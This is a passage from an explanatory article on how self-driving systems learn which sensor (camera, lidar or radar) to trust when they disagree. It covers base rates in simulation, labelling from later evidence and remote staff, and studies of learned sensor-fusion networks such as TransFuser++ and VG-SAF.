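Researchers could stage a thousand rare conflicts in simulation and ask people which of two responses they prefer. That would be a good way to learn about goals, such as how many needless stops people would accept to prevent one collision. The simulation can't show how often a real lidar is wrong in fog, because whoever builds it chooses the lidar's error rate.

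That choice can reverse the answer. In the fog example, where the radar reported a lorry and the other two sensors didn't, the chance that the lorry was real was only about 0.9%, because lorries block the lane at just one place in 10,000. But researchers might put a lorry in half of their scenes to get plenty of useful cases, and the same three reports would then mean a 99% chance. Participants would learn that the radar is almost always right in such a conflict, when on the road it would almost always be wrong.

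### Finding out who was right

The car itself often collects the best evidence a few seconds later. If the radar reports a lorry 80 metres ahead, the other sensors will have a much better view at 20 metres, or the car will have driven through the spot and found it empty. A program can compare each early report with what turned out to be there and count how often each sensor was right, with separate counts for fog, rain and darkness. Hand-designed fusion needs these figures for Bayes' rule. Engineers can also use them to calibrate confidence scores, so that about 40% of the objects detected with 40% confidence turn out to be real.

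This method needs no human labels, but it works best for stationary objects. If a pedestrian steps back onto the pavement before the car arrives, the program may record a correct detection as a false alarm. If the car turns away to avoid an obstacle, the program may never confirm whether the obstacle was real. And if every sensor misses something that the car narrowly passes, there is no report to check.

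Trained safety drivers can fill some of those gaps. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian the car hasn't detected, the braking marks when the car missed the pedestrian. But because the driver took over, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. They still need the logs to find the subsystem responsible, and a driver may not be watching the road, as the Tempe crash showed.

Remote staff can answer questions of fact, such as whether an object is a lorry or a sign, without knowing anything about sensors, but their answers can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is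 this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

Using that answer as a training label would have taught Waymo's software that a correct detection was a false alarm. Training it to copy the surrounding traffic would have had much the same effect, because five other vehicles also passed the bus. Gilpin's warning about emergency vehicles applies to ordinary drivers as well.

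Even a low rate of human error can distort what a car learns about rare dangers. Suppose remote staff review 10,000 uncertain detections, of which 100 are real people, and they answer wrongly 5% of the time. They will confirm 95 of the people but also mistake 495 of the 9,900 false alarms for people. The car would then estimate that 5.9% of its uncertain detections are real, when the true figure is 1%. Engineers who know the staff's error rate can correct that estimate, but they still won't know which five real people the staff dismissed. A second reviewer might identify them.

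Crash investigators can check a car's records against independent evidence, such as footage from the school bus's own cameras in Austin. But their reviews are slow, and early accounts can attribute a crash to the wrong part, as Gilpin's did for the Tempe crash. A company that had re-ranked its cars' subsystems to fit that account would have given the cameras lower priority because of lidar's errors.

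Crash reviews also cover only failures. A sensor that appears in ten crash reports may have been right in a million other conflicts, so engineers need to count both the crashes and the conflicts it got right.

### Networks that learn to combine sensors

Many recent systems have no written order of trust. One part of a neural network turns camera images into a grid of numbers, another does the same with lidar data, and further layers combine the two. In an end-to-end system, the network also outputs the trajectory. Training adjusts the network's weights until its trajectories match recorded driving, and any preference for one sensor over another is implicit in those weights.

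Recorded driving can teach such a preference only where the sensors disagree. Suppose a very simple network estimates the distance to an object from the camera's estimate $x_c$ and the lidar's estimate $x_l$:

$$\hat{x} = wx_c + (1-w)x_l$$

If both estimates are 50 metres, the combined estimate is 50 metres for any weight $w$. The car can therefore learn $w$ only from examples where the two estimates differ, and dangerous differences are rare in recorded driving, as they are in everyday driving.

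*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in the CARLA simulator on situations missing from its standard scenarios. Five of the models use only cameras, one gets the positions of objects directly from the simulator, and one, TransFuser++, combines a camera with lidar. TransFuser++ did best on the unfamiliar routes, scoring 67.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines driving quality with the share of routes completed successfully.

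Yet TransFuser++ drove into unfamiliar obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. In another test, a wall blocked the road, and in four cases out of five the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. The scores of TransFuser++ and the other leading models fell from around 100 to 0.

More trust in lidar may not prevent this failure. Lidar measures the wall's surface, whatever is printed on it, so the car seems to have trusted the camera too much, but other results suggest that the network has learned to stop only in familiar situations. When vehicles blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ correctly detected one in its path but still planned to drive on at full speed. The model that received perfect object positions lost more of its score in that test than any other model.

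These failures are also hard to assign to a subsystem, because an end-to-end network may not have separate subsystems. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses a language model to attribute each collision to the foreground, the background or the weather. That could help engineers choose what kind of scenes to collect for further training, but it would not show which sensor's data the network misused.

### Removing or damaging a sensor

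Engineers can find out which sensors a trained network relies on by taking one away. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained a network to detect objects with cameras and lidar, randomly withholding sensor data with a probability of 15% to prepare it for failures. The network kept 85.2% of its usual detection accuracy without cameras but only 67.3% without lidar, so it depended more on lidar.

Camera-radar networks can instead favor the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs with eight ways of disturbing the images and three ways of disturbing the radar data. Even moderate image disturbances severely worsened the networks' object detection and distance estimates, while radar disturbances did less harm. The paper links this difference to designs that rely mainly on the camera and limit the influence of unreliable radar readings.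 Which sensor a network favors therefore depends on its design as well as the sensors.

Those tests measured perception, whereas *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured driving on 36 simulated routes. Its network, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of each sensor's data is and gives less reliable parts less influence. The paper compares VG-SAF with TransFuser, an earlier relative of TransFuser++, and with a network that always gives both sensors equal weight. The table shows driving scores out of 100, which fall when the car fails to finish a route or breaks traffic rules.

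| Network | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor only | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding a healthy sensor to a damaged one did not help when the two had equal weights. That fits Musk's objection to extra sensors, but TransFuser and VG-SAF did much better with the same kinds of sensors.

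VG-SAF led TransFuser by 8.5 to 13.7 points, but the size of the lead is uncertain because most of the scores varied by five to seven points across only three runs. Tao and colleagues also didn't test other networks designed to cope with damaged sensors. One of those, *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), uses a simpler method that passes on only one sensor's data when the other's is missing or corrupted. That suits the failure of a whole sensor, while VG-SAF can discount a muddy patch on the lens and keep the rest of the image.

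### Can a person read or change the trust?

In most of these networks, nobody can look up how much the software trusts the camera, but VG-SAF calculates a trust score for each sensor. It learned this from simulated damage, such as mud, glare, darkness and blocked laser beams. The program that added the damage recorded where it was, so nobody had to label anything. Where part of a camera image was completely destroyed, the network was trained to output about 20 times the normal uncertainty. Simulation also avoids the problem that faults are rare, because it makes them common in training.

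While driving, the network summarises the uncertainty of the camera data as $s_c$ and of the lidar data as $s_l$. Its trust in the camera is:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta_c s_c - \eta_l s_l}}$$

Trust in lidar is $1 - t_c$. The network learns $\eta_c$ and $\eta_l$ in training, and both must be positive, so greater uncertainty about a sensor can only lower the trust in it. The designers then compress the scores into a range from 0.15 to 0.85 so the network can't ignore either sensor completely.

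This is close to a trust ranking that a person could inspect. An engineer could watch the scores change as the car drives into fog, or change the hand-set minimum of 0.15.

The scores aren't reliable yet. Total signal loss lowered trust in lidar by 0.47 but trust in the camera by only 0.11. In another test, with the camera data 90% damaged and the lidar data intact, the camera still got an average weight of 0.38, compared with 0.34 for lidar. When both were damaged, the camera's weight rose. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales don't match, and they suggest further calibration and a separate signal of each sensor's health for total failures. They also caution that real faults may differ from the simulated ones.

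Even a well-calibrated score of this kind would measure how degraded a sensor's data is, not whether the data leads to the right conclusion. A camera's image of the wall with a road printed on it is clear, so trust in the camera would probably stay high even though the lidar was right.

Changing the scores is riskier than reading them. An engineer could raise $\eta_c$ to make trust in the camera fall faster, but the rest of the network learned to drive with the old value and might respond badly to the new one. Any change would need new testing, so the score is unsuitable as a setting for passengers to adjust.

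People had almost no part in teaching VG-SAF which sensor to trust. It learned to drive from CARLA's autopilot and to recognise faults from simulated damage. People could still help check it by reviewing recorded sensor conflicts from real roads and saying what was actually there. Engineers could then count how often the sensor with the higher trust score had been right.
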